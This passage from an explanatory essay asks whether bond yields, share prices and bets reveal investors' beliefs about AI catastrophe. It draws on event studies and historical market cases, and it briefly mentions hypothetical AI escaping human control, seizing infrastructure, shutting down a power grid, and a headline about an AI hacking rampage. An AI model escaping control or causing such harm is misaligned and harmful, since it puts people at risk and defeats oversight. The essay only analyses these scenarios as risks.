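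The total is also hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Unless other news kept raising it, investors in 2022 must have put the chance at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least about 26% over a decade. Few investors seem to have ever thought it was that high. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

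Comparing Treasury bonds with TIPS further tests whether beliefs about extreme outcomes could be the only cause of the fall in yields. A change in the chance of extinction wouldn't alter the ratio between the prices of a Treasury bond and a TIPS bond of the same maturity, just as it wouldn't for the two claims due on the same date in the earlier example. But Treasuries gained on TIPS around the releases, at maturities of nine years and more. Something else must have changed too, and most likely investors expected less inflation in the long run. Lower expected inflation explains only why Treasuries did better than TIPS, not why TIPS yields fell. A lower chance of extinction or abundance could still account for all of that fall.

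The study supports different conclusions about investors, depending partly on the question. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi circulated a version that covered only model releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found falling yields. Marginal Revolution posted the abstract and answered the title's question, whether markets believe in transformative AI, with "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously, because bonds unrelated to AI companies moved when new models came out. Both conclusions are reasonable. Falling yields are evidence against a growing belief in explosive growth or doom, but a reaction of any kind suggests that investors think AI matters for the whole economy.

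### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several economists have proposed explanations in which investors become more optimistic about AI and yields fall anyway. If one of these explanations is right, falling yields aren't evidence that investors feel safer.

Caleb Maresca suggests that AI could lower safe interest rates because its gains may go to shareholders while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds lose income. In his model, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The Ramsey rule shows roughly how. With an impatience of 1% and a risk aversion of 2, savers who expect their own spending to shrink by 0.5% a year will accept a rate of 0%, however fast the rest of the economy grows. If they also believed in a 1% yearly risk of extinction,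 they would want 1%, which is still less than the 3% they would want if they expected their spending to grow by 1% a year and saw no risk of extinction. Low yields would therefore be compatible with a serious fear of extinction.

The economist Ricardo Caballero starts from the fact that rich people save more of their money. When AI shares rise, most of the gain goes to wealthy households, who put much of it into other investments, including safe bonds. That pushes yields down, which helps keep share prices high. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this explanation doesn't require anyone to expect a worse future, which makes it more cheerful than Maresca's. If it is right, yields fall because of the stock market boom and not because of danger. Share prices would then be expected to rise around the releases, so the lack of any clear rise in the S&P 500 or Nvidia counts slightly against it.

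US government debt may also not be as safe as the simple model assumes. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post by Kung and Paron with Hanno Lustig, describes the falling yields as a puzzle, because standard theory predicts that good news about growth will raise real rates. Their explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, is that faster growth would bring in more tax and make the government's debts easier to repay. Investors would then accept a lower yield because Treasuries had become safer. This effect could hide a growing fear of extinction. If better public finances took 0.3 percentage points off the yield and a higher risk of extinction added 0.2, the yield would still fall by 0.1.

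This explanation is easier to check than the others, and so far the data don't support it. If Treasuries had become safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but its price moved much as it did around random dates. The gap between corporate and government yields might also have widened, since companies' debts wouldn't have become safer to the same extent, but it didn't widen around the "faster" releases. Andrews and Farboodi don't treat the corporate evidence as decisive, because AI news can also affect how safe companies look.

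None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news about AI progress but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news wasn't really bad. Metaculus also asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and the average forecast rose by 0.5 points even around the "slower" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the "faster" ones.

The biggest challenge to Andrews and Farboodi's findings comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. All 30 dates in their study are for closed models, which users can reach only through the company that made them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points from 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 days after it. Around open releases, they rose by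 0.11 to 0.15 points. When he combined both kinds, he found no significant change.

If yields measured the chance of an extreme outcome, this would mean that investors thought closed models made disaster or abundance less likely and open models made it more likely. Some people consider open models more dangerous because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a model after its release. But the two kinds use similar technology, and Björkegren found no clear difference between strong and weak models, or between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it away. He suggests a more ordinary explanation, that open models lead many more firms to borrow and invest, which would raise interest rates. He also warns that the releases are few and may coincide with other news.

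He found no difference by Metaculus date, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Andrews and Farboodi, because he pooled open and closed models, which seem to have opposite effects. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, they still found that yields fell around the "faster" releases, though with less statistical significance. The opposite effects are the most discouraging result for anyone hoping to use bond yields as an alarm, because a new model could move yields up or down depending on its licence, even if investors' view of the danger stayed the same.

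## How well prices revealed earlier dangers

Nobody can yet check whether share prices and bond yields accurately reflect the danger from AI, because the outcome is not yet known, but earlier dangers allow such a check. In the two most famous successes, share prices pointed to a secret that a few people already knew.

### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986, shortly after launch. Its four main contractors were all listed companies. Rockwell built the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets. In June, a presidential commission concluded that the seals in the boosters had failed because they lost their resilience in the cold.

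In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) examined how long investors took to reach the same conclusion. They compared each company's return on the day with its daily returns over the previous three months.

| Company | Return on January 28 | Typical daily move | Share of sales to NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | −11.9% | 1.9% | 18.2% |
| Martin Marietta | −3.3% | 1.8% | 11.0% |
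| Rockwell | −2.5% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Lockheed | −2.1% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

Morton Thiokol's fall was more than six times its typical daily move, while none of the other three companies fell by even twice theirs. Some of the fall probably had nothing to do with blame, as investors may have expected delays to the whole shuttle programme. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Frederick, Blose and colleagues, 1996) found that NASA's contractors as a group had a significantly negative abnormal return that day. But the other three companies lost only about a quarter of a percent for each percentage point of their sales that went to NASA. At that rate, Morton Thiokol would have lost less than 5%, so the remaining 7 percentage points of its fall look like the result of blame.

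After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices took a few hours to single out Morton Thiokol from the other three main shuttle contractors. The news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47, and five minutes later the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol because of a rush of sell orders. The other three kept trading and fell 5% to 8.5% at their lowest. When Morton Thiokol's shares traded again at 12:36, they were down 6% and Martin Marietta's were down almost 8%, so anyone looking only at prices would have suspected the wrong company. Then the other three recovered part of their losses while Morton Thiokol kept falling. Maloney and Mulherin count the trading halt as a sign that the market had identified the company responsible within minutes.

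The day's fall took about $200 million off Morton Thiokol's value, close to what the disaster eventually cost the company. Maloney and Mulherin calculated that cost by adding $17 million in settlements and forfeited fees, $40 million in lost profit on repair work, and $150 million in lost profit on a contract the company decided not to bid for. The match is partly luck, because the last two figures assume a profit rate of 10% and because investors who weren't yet certain of the cause should have taken off less than the full cost.

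NASA had expressed concern about the seals as early as 1982, and Morton Thiokol's engineers recommended postponing the launch that morning. Yet Maloney and Mulherin found no record of the company's executives selling shares that day. Engineers and junior managers didn't have to report their trades, but even if they made every sale between the explosion and the halt, they avoided only about $114,000 in losses.

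The shares didn't fall before the launch, although people inside the company were already worried. A warning would have been hard to see anyway, because if investors had put the chance of a disaster at 10%, the shares should have been about 1.2% lower, which is less than a typical day's move. Share prices did show who was to blame after everyone had watched the disaster, but working that out is much easier than predicting a disaster.

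### The fuel in the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He wanted to know which metal the new hydrogen bomb used, but the engineers wouldn't tell him. So he looked up which companies produced the likely metals, followed their share prices, and noticed that shares in Lithium Corporation of America were rising much faster than the rest. He correctly inferred that the metal was lithium and circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", which RAND told him to withdraw two days later.

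The memo no longer exists. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from prices in old newspapers. He compared Lithium Corporation with producers of beryllium, thallium and thorium, and left out companies such as DuPont that were too large and varied for one metal to affect their share price much. The United States first tested a lithium-fuelled bomb on March 1, 1954. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 73% in the two months before the test and 461% over the year. Shares in the other three companies rose between 61% and 64% that year, and the Dow Jones index 43%.

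However, some of the secret was already public. On January 28, 1954, the Wall Street Journal described lithium as the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb. Investors also had ordinary reasons to buy the shares. Makers of grease and ceramics wanted more lithium, and the company's profit for the first nine months of 1953 was almost seven times its profit for the same period of 1952.

Alchian's memory of the prices doesn't match the record either. He recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and writing the memo in January. But they ended 1953 at just over $5 and didn't reach $13 until three weeks after the test. If he did write the memo in January, he had much weaker evidence than the 461% gain.

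In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) ran a formal event study on the last five months of 1953. Lithium Corporation's cumulative abnormal return became statistically significant in mid-November and mostly stayed so until mid-December. But the result is fragile. It misses the usual 5% threshold if normal returns are estimated from data up to the end of June rather than July. If the estimate also includes data from after the bomb test, the abnormal return is mostly insignificant until the end of March 1954. And with four candidate metals, there is about a 19% chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold by luck, if their returns were independent.

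People retell the Challenger and lithium stories because the market was right. They tend to forget cases where share prices pointed to the wrong contractor or metal, so these two successes can't show how often the method works.

Like cybersecurity shares in 2026, Lithium Corporation's shares gained as the world became more dangerous. Newhard suggests that investors may have foreseen the arms race, in which the United States went from 1,436 nuclear warheads in 1953 to 31,255 in 1967. The high share price was evidence that the government would buy lithium, but it didn't indicate whether anyone would use the bombs.

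### Bond prices before the First World War

Before 1914, people widely believed that a major European war would be terrible for financial markets, according to *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson, 2005). If investors had thought such a war was likely, the governments that might fight in it should have had to pay more to borrow. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) includes a table of weekly yields on these governments' bonds in London, starting two days before the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on June 28, 1914.

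| Government | June 26 | July 24 | July 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Almost four weeks after the assassination, British and Russian bond yields hadn't moved. In the following week the price of British bonds fell by about 6%, and by July 31 the main stock exchanges had closed. London's didn't reopen until January.

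Austrian yields were the exception. They jumped from 4.65% to 4.94% in the week to July 17, before Austria-Hungary sent Serbia the ultimatum that led to war. Someone in Vienna may have leaked the plan, but the evidence is weak because the yield had also risen to 4.82% in mid-June, before the assassination.

A warning of the First World War would have been very valuable to investors. By 1920, British government bonds had lost 46% of their value after accounting for inflation and interest, and British shares had lost 27%. In 1918, Russia's new Bolshevik government defaulted on its predecessors' bonds, which were nearly worthless by the 1930s. A British investor who had switched to leading American shares just before the war would have been 47% better off, on average, between 1914 and 1923.

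Ferguson thinks investors knew a great war was possible but had no basis for giving it a probability. He also argues that the war can't have been very likely, because otherwise more of these well-informed people would have seen it coming. He may be right, but the argument is circular as a test of prices, because it assumes that investors' calm is evidence of low odds. Investors would have been just as surprised if the odds had been high and they had misjudged them.

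Prices gave much more warning of the Second World War. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler took office in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935. The Depression had also led many governments to default, so fear of war wasn't the only cause. Ferguson believes investors had learned from 1914, and tentatively suggests that they forget such lessons after about 25 years. Investors have no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from.

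### The first weeks of COVID-19

*1914 and 2020* (Ferguson, 2020) compares the First World War with the pandemic, which also surprised most people despite many warnings. Share prices revealed the danger of the pandemic somewhat better than that of the war. *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) compares how different companies' shares performed during three periods in the first months of 2020, which it calls incubation, outbreak and fever. The incubation period ran from January 2 to 17, according to LeCompte's summary in *COVID-19 and U.S. Stock Returns*.

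In January and February, shares in American companies that relied on Chinese suppliers or exported heavily to China did worse than others in their industries. The March version of the study concluded that sophisticated investors had probably started to price in the virus in the first half of January, before managers and analysts reacted to it. This conclusion warrants some caution because the United States and China signed a trade deal on January 15 that affected many of the same companies.

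The market as a whole reacted much later. The S&P 500 closed at a record on February 19, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then lost about a third of its value by March 23. Investors may still have taken the danger into account before the fall. If they had put the chance of such a fall at 20%, the index should have been about 7% lower than otherwise, and good news about profits could have hidden that. But few people who saw a 20% chance of losing a third of their money in a month would have been comfortable holding shares.

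The differences between companies probably appeared first because an analyst can find out which companies buy parts from China, while in January nobody could reliably predict whether the virus would spread around the world. The later fall wasn't a reliable guide to the eventual damage, since the index was back at a record by August, after governments and central banks had spent heavily to support the economy.

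### Nuclear war

Investors who bet on disaster in 1914 or 2020 could expect to collect if they were right, but those who bet on an all-out nuclear war might not. On the evening of Monday, October 22, 1962, President Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Dow Jones index fell about 2% on Tuesday and rose more than 3% on Wednesday, as Soviet ships stopped or turned back before reaching the American blockade. It had fallen 5.7% on one day that May, when there was no comparable danger.

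Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If a war would have halved the value of American shares, investors who suddenly adopted Kennedy's lower figure should have pushed the index down about 17%. On the same assumption, a 2% fall means they raised their estimate of the chance of war by only 4 percentage points.

That calculation applies only to a war that left investors alive and markets working. In 1962 the Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States, so many American investors could have survived a war. The small fall in prices is therefore some evidence that they thought even a limited war unlikely, but it is very weak evidence about the chance of a war that killed nearly everyone. The peaceful ending doesn't settle whether Kennedy or the market was closer to the truth, because an event with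 a one-in-three chance usually doesn't happen.

In 2022 Peter Berezin, the chief global strategist at BCA Research, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the coming year at 10% but still told clients to stay bullish on shares for the next 12 months. He reasoned that nobody can hedge such a war, because a portfolio's contents make no difference if a missile is coming. He concluded that, from a financial perspective, "you should largely ignore existential risk", meaning risks to civilisation or humanity as a whole.

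A column in Daily Maverick objected that the risk still affects what a share is worth today. Suppose a share will pay $100 in a year unless there is a nuclear war. Ignoring interest, a 10% chance of war makes that payment worth $90 to somebody who could spend the money now instead. If every investor followed Berezin's advice, the price would be $100 whether the chance of war was 1% or 10%, and nobody could learn anything about the danger from it. If investors later took the 10% seriously, the price would drop to $90, and shareholders would lose money even though no war had happened. The column calls this an "apocalypse-denial bubble".

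Berezin is right that the danger is no reason to prefer government bonds to shares, because, like extinction, it lowers the prices of both in the same proportion. The column is also right that both could be overpriced compared with spending the money today, which is a separate question.

Interest rates offer a rough check. Lenders who thought there was a 10% chance of annihilation within a year would want about 11 percentage points more interest on a one-year loan (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, one-year US government bonds yielded less than 2%. Either lenders thought the chance was far below 10%, or they were ignoring it, as Berezin recommended.

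The column doesn't prove that investors were underestimating the danger. It predicts that denial can't last forever, but a correction would be hard to recognise. For example, the S&P 500 fell 19% in 2022, but high inflation and quickly rising interest rates are enough to explain a fall of that size.

### Disasters missing from the record

A disaster that hasn't happened leaves no trace in past returns, however likely it was. The good returns of investors who ignored nuclear war for decades therefore don't show that they were right to ignore it. Suppose shares earn 7% in every year without a nuclear war and lose everything in a year with one. The table shows what an investor would find looking back over 80 years without a nuclear war.

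| True yearly chance of war | Chance of 80 years without one | Return in the record | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 7% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 7% | 5.9% |
| 3% | 9% | 7% | 3.8% |

Every row uses the same record of 80 years without war. That record is decent evidence against a yearly chance of war of 4% or more, which would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. But it is quite compatible with a yearly chance of 1%, which adds up to a 55% chance of war over 80 years.

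Prices can look irrational when they reflect a danger that has not yet occurred, which economists call the peso problem. Mexico fixed its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar from 1954 to 1976. In the years before the fixed rate ended, Mexican interest rates were higher than American ones, as if lenders expected the peso to fall. A researcher with data up to 1975 might have decided that the lenders were irrational, but in 1976 the peso lost more than a third of its value.

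High past returns on shares are ambiguous for the same reason. Investors may have been too gloomy, they may have been paid for bearing the risk of a disaster that happened not to occur, or they may never have thought about that risk.

Records from other countries help in judging the risk of smaller disasters. Ferguson cites a count of about seventy severe falls in output or consumption in developed countries, roughly a third of them caused by war. Someone who studied only American shares would miss most of these, along with the Russian bondholders who lost almost everything. No such comparison is possible for human extinction, because anyone who can study the record belongs to a species that has survived, and the record would look that way even if extinction had been likely.

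### What separates the cases

| Danger | Who had the information | Did losses differ between investments? | Time until the outcome | Could investors collect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for Challenger | Engineers and NASA staff | Yes, by company | Months | Yes |
| Fuel of the hydrogen bomb | Scientists and officials | Yes, by company | Months | Yes |
| First World War | At most a few officials | Yes, by country | Weeks | Mostly, after a delay |
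| COVID-19 | Nobody had all of it | Yes, by industry and supplier | Weeks | Yes |
| Nuclear war in 1962 | Nobody | Little, in an all-out war | Days | Perhaps not |

Information seems to matter most to whether prices reveal a danger. Before the First World War and COVID-19, investors could have profited quickly from being right, and most of them would have survived to spend the money. Prices still gave little warning of how bad things would get, because hardly anyone knew. Even when some people know of a danger, prices may not reflect it, as the calm price of Morton Thiokol's shares before the Challenger launch shows.

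Comparing companies' share prices helps reveal a danger because it cancels out whatever affects the whole market, as long as the companies are specialised enough. Prices are also more useful when the danger becomes clear quickly, because a trader who is right ten years early may run out of money before then. Neither of these helps if investors would not survive to collect their profits.

Some dangers from AI resemble the Challenger case. If an AI system shut down a power grid, engineers at the company that built it might know why, the company would lose more than its competitors, and an inquiry would report within a year or so. If the company were listed, share prices might well reveal that it was responsible before the inquiry did. Whether a future superintelligence would escape human control is more like the question investors faced in early July 1914, except that the resulting catastrophe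 might leave nobody alive to trade afterwards.

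## Whether people who fear catastrophe should bet on it

Prices gave little warning of the First World War, probably because hardly anyone knew it was coming. With AI, many people say they see a disaster coming, and several have published their odds. If they are right and other investors are wrong, they might be able to profit. Cowen has been asking them since 2024 why they don't try.

### Cowen's challenge

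Economists like to test beliefs by asking for a bet. Cowen's colleague Tabarrok once called a bet "a tax on bullshit", according to an Economist column carried by Hindustan Times.

In August 2026 Cowen suggested in Marginal Revolution that people worried about an AI catastrophe keep most of their money in ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if the market falls a long way. They would still gain if AI made the economy boom. If no disaster came, they would have paid for insurance they didn't need.

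The case for betting is strong if worried people think a crash is more likely than other investors do, because put options should then look cheap to them. If Cowen is right that most bad scenarios involve earlier crises, the puts would pay out well before everyone died. Someone who turns down a bet that looks good given their stated beliefs may not really hold them. Cowen suspects that worried people sense, deep down, that AI will have significant costs but "really won't be that bad after all".

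He says few of them, if any, are buying such puts. That may well be true, but he cites no survey of their investments.

### What the puts would have to pay

Suppose protection costs 1% of a person's wealth each year and pays 20 times its cost in a crash. Someone with $500,000 would spend $5,000 a year and receive $100,000 if the market crashed. On average she breaks even if the yearly chance of a crash is

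1 ÷ 20 = 5%.

Some disasters would pay her nothing, though. Everyone might die at once, the exchange might fail, or there might be nothing left to buy. If only half of disasters leave her with a paid contract and usable money, the chance of disaster has to be

5% ÷ 0.5 = 10%.

A 10% chance each year comes to 65% over ten years, far above most published odds. Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. At that rate, if puts paid out in half of the disasters, each dollar spent on them would return about 10 cents on average.

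This example understates Cowen's case, because puts also pay in crashes that have nothing to do with AI. If the chance of an ordinary crash is 3% a year, AI disasters need to add only 2 percentage points to the chance of a payout. A 4% yearly chance of an AI disaster is then enough, even if the puts pay nothing in half of those disasters.

People also buy insurance that loses money on average, because it pays out when they badly need the money. With a risk aversion of 3, as in the earlier example, someone whose spending falls by 30% values an extra dollar about 2.9 times as much as usual. The table, which leaves out ordinary crashes, shows how likely a disaster must be before a small amount of protection is worth buying. The figures in brackets are the same chances over ten years.

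| Share of disasters in which the puts pay | Chance needed to break even on average | Chance needed if a dollar is worth 2.9 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% (40%) | 1.7% (16%) |
| Half | 10% (65%) | 3.4% (29%) |
| A fifth | 25% (94%) | 8.6% (59%) |

Whether to bet depends heavily on what kind of disaster the person expects. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance but thinks a survivable crash is no more likely than other investors do has no AI-related reason to buy puts. If she doesn't own any, we can infer that she doesn't think a survivable crash is unusually likely, but we learn very little about how likely she thinks extinction is.

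### No payoff after extinction

The science writer Tom Chivers made the best-known objection to shorting the market, in a passage that Cowen quoted. Chivers thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a smaller but real chance that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless. Cowen's answer is to sell the puts during the crises that come before the catastrophe. In 2024 he had suggested on Marginal Revolution that anyone with no use for the profits could send them to Somalia to relieve suffering in the years left.

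A critic on Twitter replied that there would be no such crises, because AIs would control all infrastructure before any humans started to worry. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen pointed out that the critic was a human who was already worried. He argued that other people should notice the problems too if they multiply and become more public, for example through hacking incidents. He also asked why the critic was so sure if nothing that happens in the meantime will persuade anyone else.

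That is a good question for someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. It has less force against someone who puts the risk at 10%, since she can accept that reasonable people will reach a lower number from the same evidence. A person can also forecast an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. An engineer might be confident that a bridge is too weak for the traffic it carries without knowing whether it will creak before it collapses.

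Worry can also spread without lowering share prices. By mid-September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all backing slower development, yet the S&P 500 set a record in early October. An investor who becomes convinced that extinction is likely has no safer asset to buy. Cowen could fairly reply that people who fear catastrophe have persuaded others in AI but not many investors.

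He also points out that if the world ends suddenly, a buyer who paid for the puts out of savings dies without ever having cut her spending, so the money she spent on them made no difference to her life. But if the world survives and the market doesn't crash, she will want those savings, and spending 1% of her wealth on puts every year would leave her nearly 10% poorer after a decade.

### Unknown timing and the cost of waiting

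The podcaster Rob Wiblin repeated several objections from readers of Cowen's blog, including that worried people don't know when a disaster will come or which shares to short. Cowen answered that anyone who expects calamities within ten years should buy some puts now, and that the options don't have to last ten years. The buyer can replace them as they expire. He also said that if not knowing which shares to short is a big problem, then the risk isn't very systemic. A danger to the whole economy should lower the whole index, so puts on the index would be enough.

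Replacing puts as they expire works well if the crash is sudden. Suppose that every January the investor buys a one-year put that pays only if the index falls by more than 30% that year. If the index falls 15% a year for four years, it ends up 48% lower, but she collects nothing. Puts that pay after smaller falls would avoid this, but they cost more.

Rohit Krishnan started out sympathetic to Cowen in a post on his blog, Strange Loop Canon. He asked why people who fear catastrophe wouldn't at least keep buying long-dated puts, unless they expected it to be almost instantaneous. By the end he had changed his mind about those who can't say what will happen or when, because there is very little they can bet on, but he criticized their belief as unfalsifiable. He suggested that someone with a few million dollars could ask a bank to design a special contract, though it would be complicated and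 expensive.

Short selling is more dangerous than buying puts. Suppose a man with $10,000 of savings sells $10,000 of AI shares short, and they rise 80% before collapsing. At the peak he has lost $8,000. His broker will demand more collateral as the shares rise. If he can't provide it, the broker will close the position, and he will lose most of his savings despite being right about the collapse.

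Professional investors who merely think AI shares are overpriced also worry that prices will rise while they are short. Jack Ablin of Cresset Capital told Mint's *Skeptical investors are hunting for ways to short the AI frenzy* that he wasn't prepared for a share to "run up in my face" after a positive headline. Mark Spiegel, who runs a hedge fund, had shorted Nvidia and closed the position at a small loss.

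None of this counts against Cowen's proposal to buy puts, because someone who buys a put can't lose more than she paid for it. Cowen himself is very reluctant to be net short, which means having more money bet on falls than on rises.

### AI shares may soar first

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe have bet on AI's success. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) reports that the investment advice Yglesias gets from people concerned about AI safety is mostly bullish. He followed the advice to buy Nvidia shares and made a good profit. Others suggested taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in shares, or buying call options, which pay if the stock market rises a lot. He explained that these people believe AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone. Only the first belief matters much to an investor, and the opposite of that belief is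 that AI is a bubble.

Cowen doesn't accept such investments as evidence, because a person can be completely wrong about the world and still earn a normal return on shares. Someone who bought Nvidia because she feared superintelligence made as much as someone who bought it thinking AI was harmless, so her profit is not evidence about the danger. Krishnan made the same criticism. Yglesias himself found it "a little embarrassing" that worried people aren't easier to tell apart from the optimists.

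Being bullish is a good reason not to short the market, but Cowen was recommending puts alongside shares. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, has a better defence, which is that today's share prices might be about right on a worried person's own assumptions. His answer to Cowen, in the notes to *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, is that a valuation based on a "doomer's" beliefs comes out at about 20 times next year's earnings, the same as the S&P 500.

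The earlier dividend formula shows how that could happen. If r − g is 5% and companies pay out all their earnings, shares trade at 20 times earnings. A 3% yearly risk of extinction and 3 percentage points of extra growth from AI would cancel out, leaving the multiple at 20. Someone who expected both would therefore think shares were fairly priced.

Interest rates are harder for her to explain. Faster growth and a risk of extinction should both raise them, so she ought to think long-term bonds are much too expensive. Given her beliefs, the natural trade is to sell those bonds or borrow at a fixed rate, instead of buying puts on shares. Shapira seems to recognize the difficulty, because his notes label this part of the conversation "Where Cowen Has Me".

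A boom would also make puts less useful as insurance. If the index triples and then halves, a recently bought put pays out, but a shareholder who bought before the boom is still up 50%. And if AI systems ran companies very profitably while most people did badly, share prices might rise throughout the disaster and the puts would never pay out.

### Spending or giving the money instead

A person who doubts she will live to enjoy her savings can spend more now. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposted part of an analysis that treats her decision as a standard portfolio problem. The investor chooses how much to spend each year and how to divide the rest between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares. In the model, a higher chance of doom makes her value future money less, whichever asset it comes from, so she should spend more but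 keep the same mix of investments.

In the usual version of this model, if her relative risk aversion is 1 and we ignore wages, she should spend a fraction of her wealth each year equal to her impatience plus the yearly risk of extinction. If her impatience is 2% and the risk is 1%, she spends 3%, instead of the 2% she would spend if there were no risk. On savings of $500,000, that is an extra $5,000 a year, the same as the smaller of Cowen's budgets for puts.

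The result depends on the average return and riskiness of shares staying the same over time, an assumption that Cowen would reject. This rules out a market crash on the way to extinction. The result explains why fear of a sudden end is no reason to sell shares, but it doesn't apply to someone who expects a crisis first. Even under this analysis, some beliefs about how AI shares and other shares move together might justify shorting.

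The economist Bryan Caplan has found a way to bet on extinction. The optimist pays in advance, and the pessimist repays more if the world doesn't end. Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent people predicting that AI will kill everyone. Caplan (2026) announced a second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030.

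The money doubles in less than four years, so Colburn is in effect borrowing at more than 19% a year above inflation. Ignoring ordinary interest, the bet is good for him only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by 2030 is above 50%. Someone who put that chance at 10% should agree to repay no more than about $278. Caplan would then earn around 3% a year, a low return on a loan to a near stranger.

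Caplan also says that people who took doom seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who thinks doom is more likely than not by 2030, though even she would have to plan for surviving with huge debts. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over a decade should be willing to pay an interest rate only about one percentage point higher than otherwise, which might justify a slightly bigger mortgage but hardly massive borrowing.

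Many people who fear catastrophe would rather use their money to reduce the danger. If they have $10,000, they can give it to safety research today or buy puts that might pay $200,000 in a crisis. If the puts have a 5% chance of paying, their average payout is also $10,000, so the choice depends on whether a dollar does more good now or after the crisis has started. Research takes years, which favours giving now. But governments and the public might be much more willing to act after a frightening disaster, and a group with money ready could then achieve a lot. Cowen's posts don't discuss this choice, but his suggestion about Somalia shows that he doesn't think the profits are only for the buyer.

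### Why a few informed worriers need not move prices

Even if people who fear a catastrophe are right and some of them trade on that belief, share prices might not reflect what they know, because of limits to arbitrage, the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price.

How far people who fear catastrophe could move share prices depends partly on how much money they have. If 10,000 people each spent $10,000 a year on puts, they would spend $100 million a year in total, less than 0.1% of CrowdStrike's market value at the start of 2026. That might slightly raise the price of some rarely traded options, but it wouldn't noticeably lower a share index.

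Fund managers have far more money, but most of it belongs to clients. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that clients judge a manager by recent results and tend to withdraw their money after losses, which may be when the bet is most attractive. A fund that spends 1% of its assets on crash protection every year would be about 5% behind its rivals after five calm years. If enough clients left and the fund closed in year six, it would gain nothing from a crash in year eight.

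Knowing a lot about AI doesn't protect an investor from running out of money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting very fast progress in AI, ran the hedge fund Situational Awareness. *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026) collects headlines about the fund's collapse in July. According to them, its assets fell to $10 billion after losses, and the investment firm Citadel bought its portfolio of listed shares. The headlines don't include which bets went wrong, so we can't tell from them whether Aschenbrenner was mistaken about AI or just unable to keep his positions long enough.

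It can also be hard to find someone to take the other side of a large bet. Mint reported that banks became wary of doing so after the housing crisis of 2008, when bets against risky mortgages earned the hedge-fund manager John Paulson $15 billion.

A trader who thinks shares are 10% too expensive given the risk of extinction can't expect to profit by shorting them, however much money and patience she has. She would lose money if extinction didn't happen and be dead if it did. Prices would fall only if many people spent their savings instead of investing them, or if investors came to fear the danger and sold before it arrived.

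### What investors say

Interviews that Axios published on September 10, 2026 suggest that some of the investors who set share prices haven't thought about catastrophe at all. The S&P analyst Naveen Sarma answered "No" when asked whether AI investors care about an apocalypse, and said the question doesn't generally come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the attention was helpful to a company about to sell shares. Axios concluded that an investor can't do much about the end of civilisation.

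These interviews are weak evidence about the beliefs behind prices. Axios quoted only four people, two of them analysts who study companies. Investors may also have dismissed a danger long ago and so not raise it in meetings, just as few fund managers discuss asteroids. Still, if professional investors rarely ask how likely a catastrophe is, it is harder to treat a calm market as their considered estimate of the risk.

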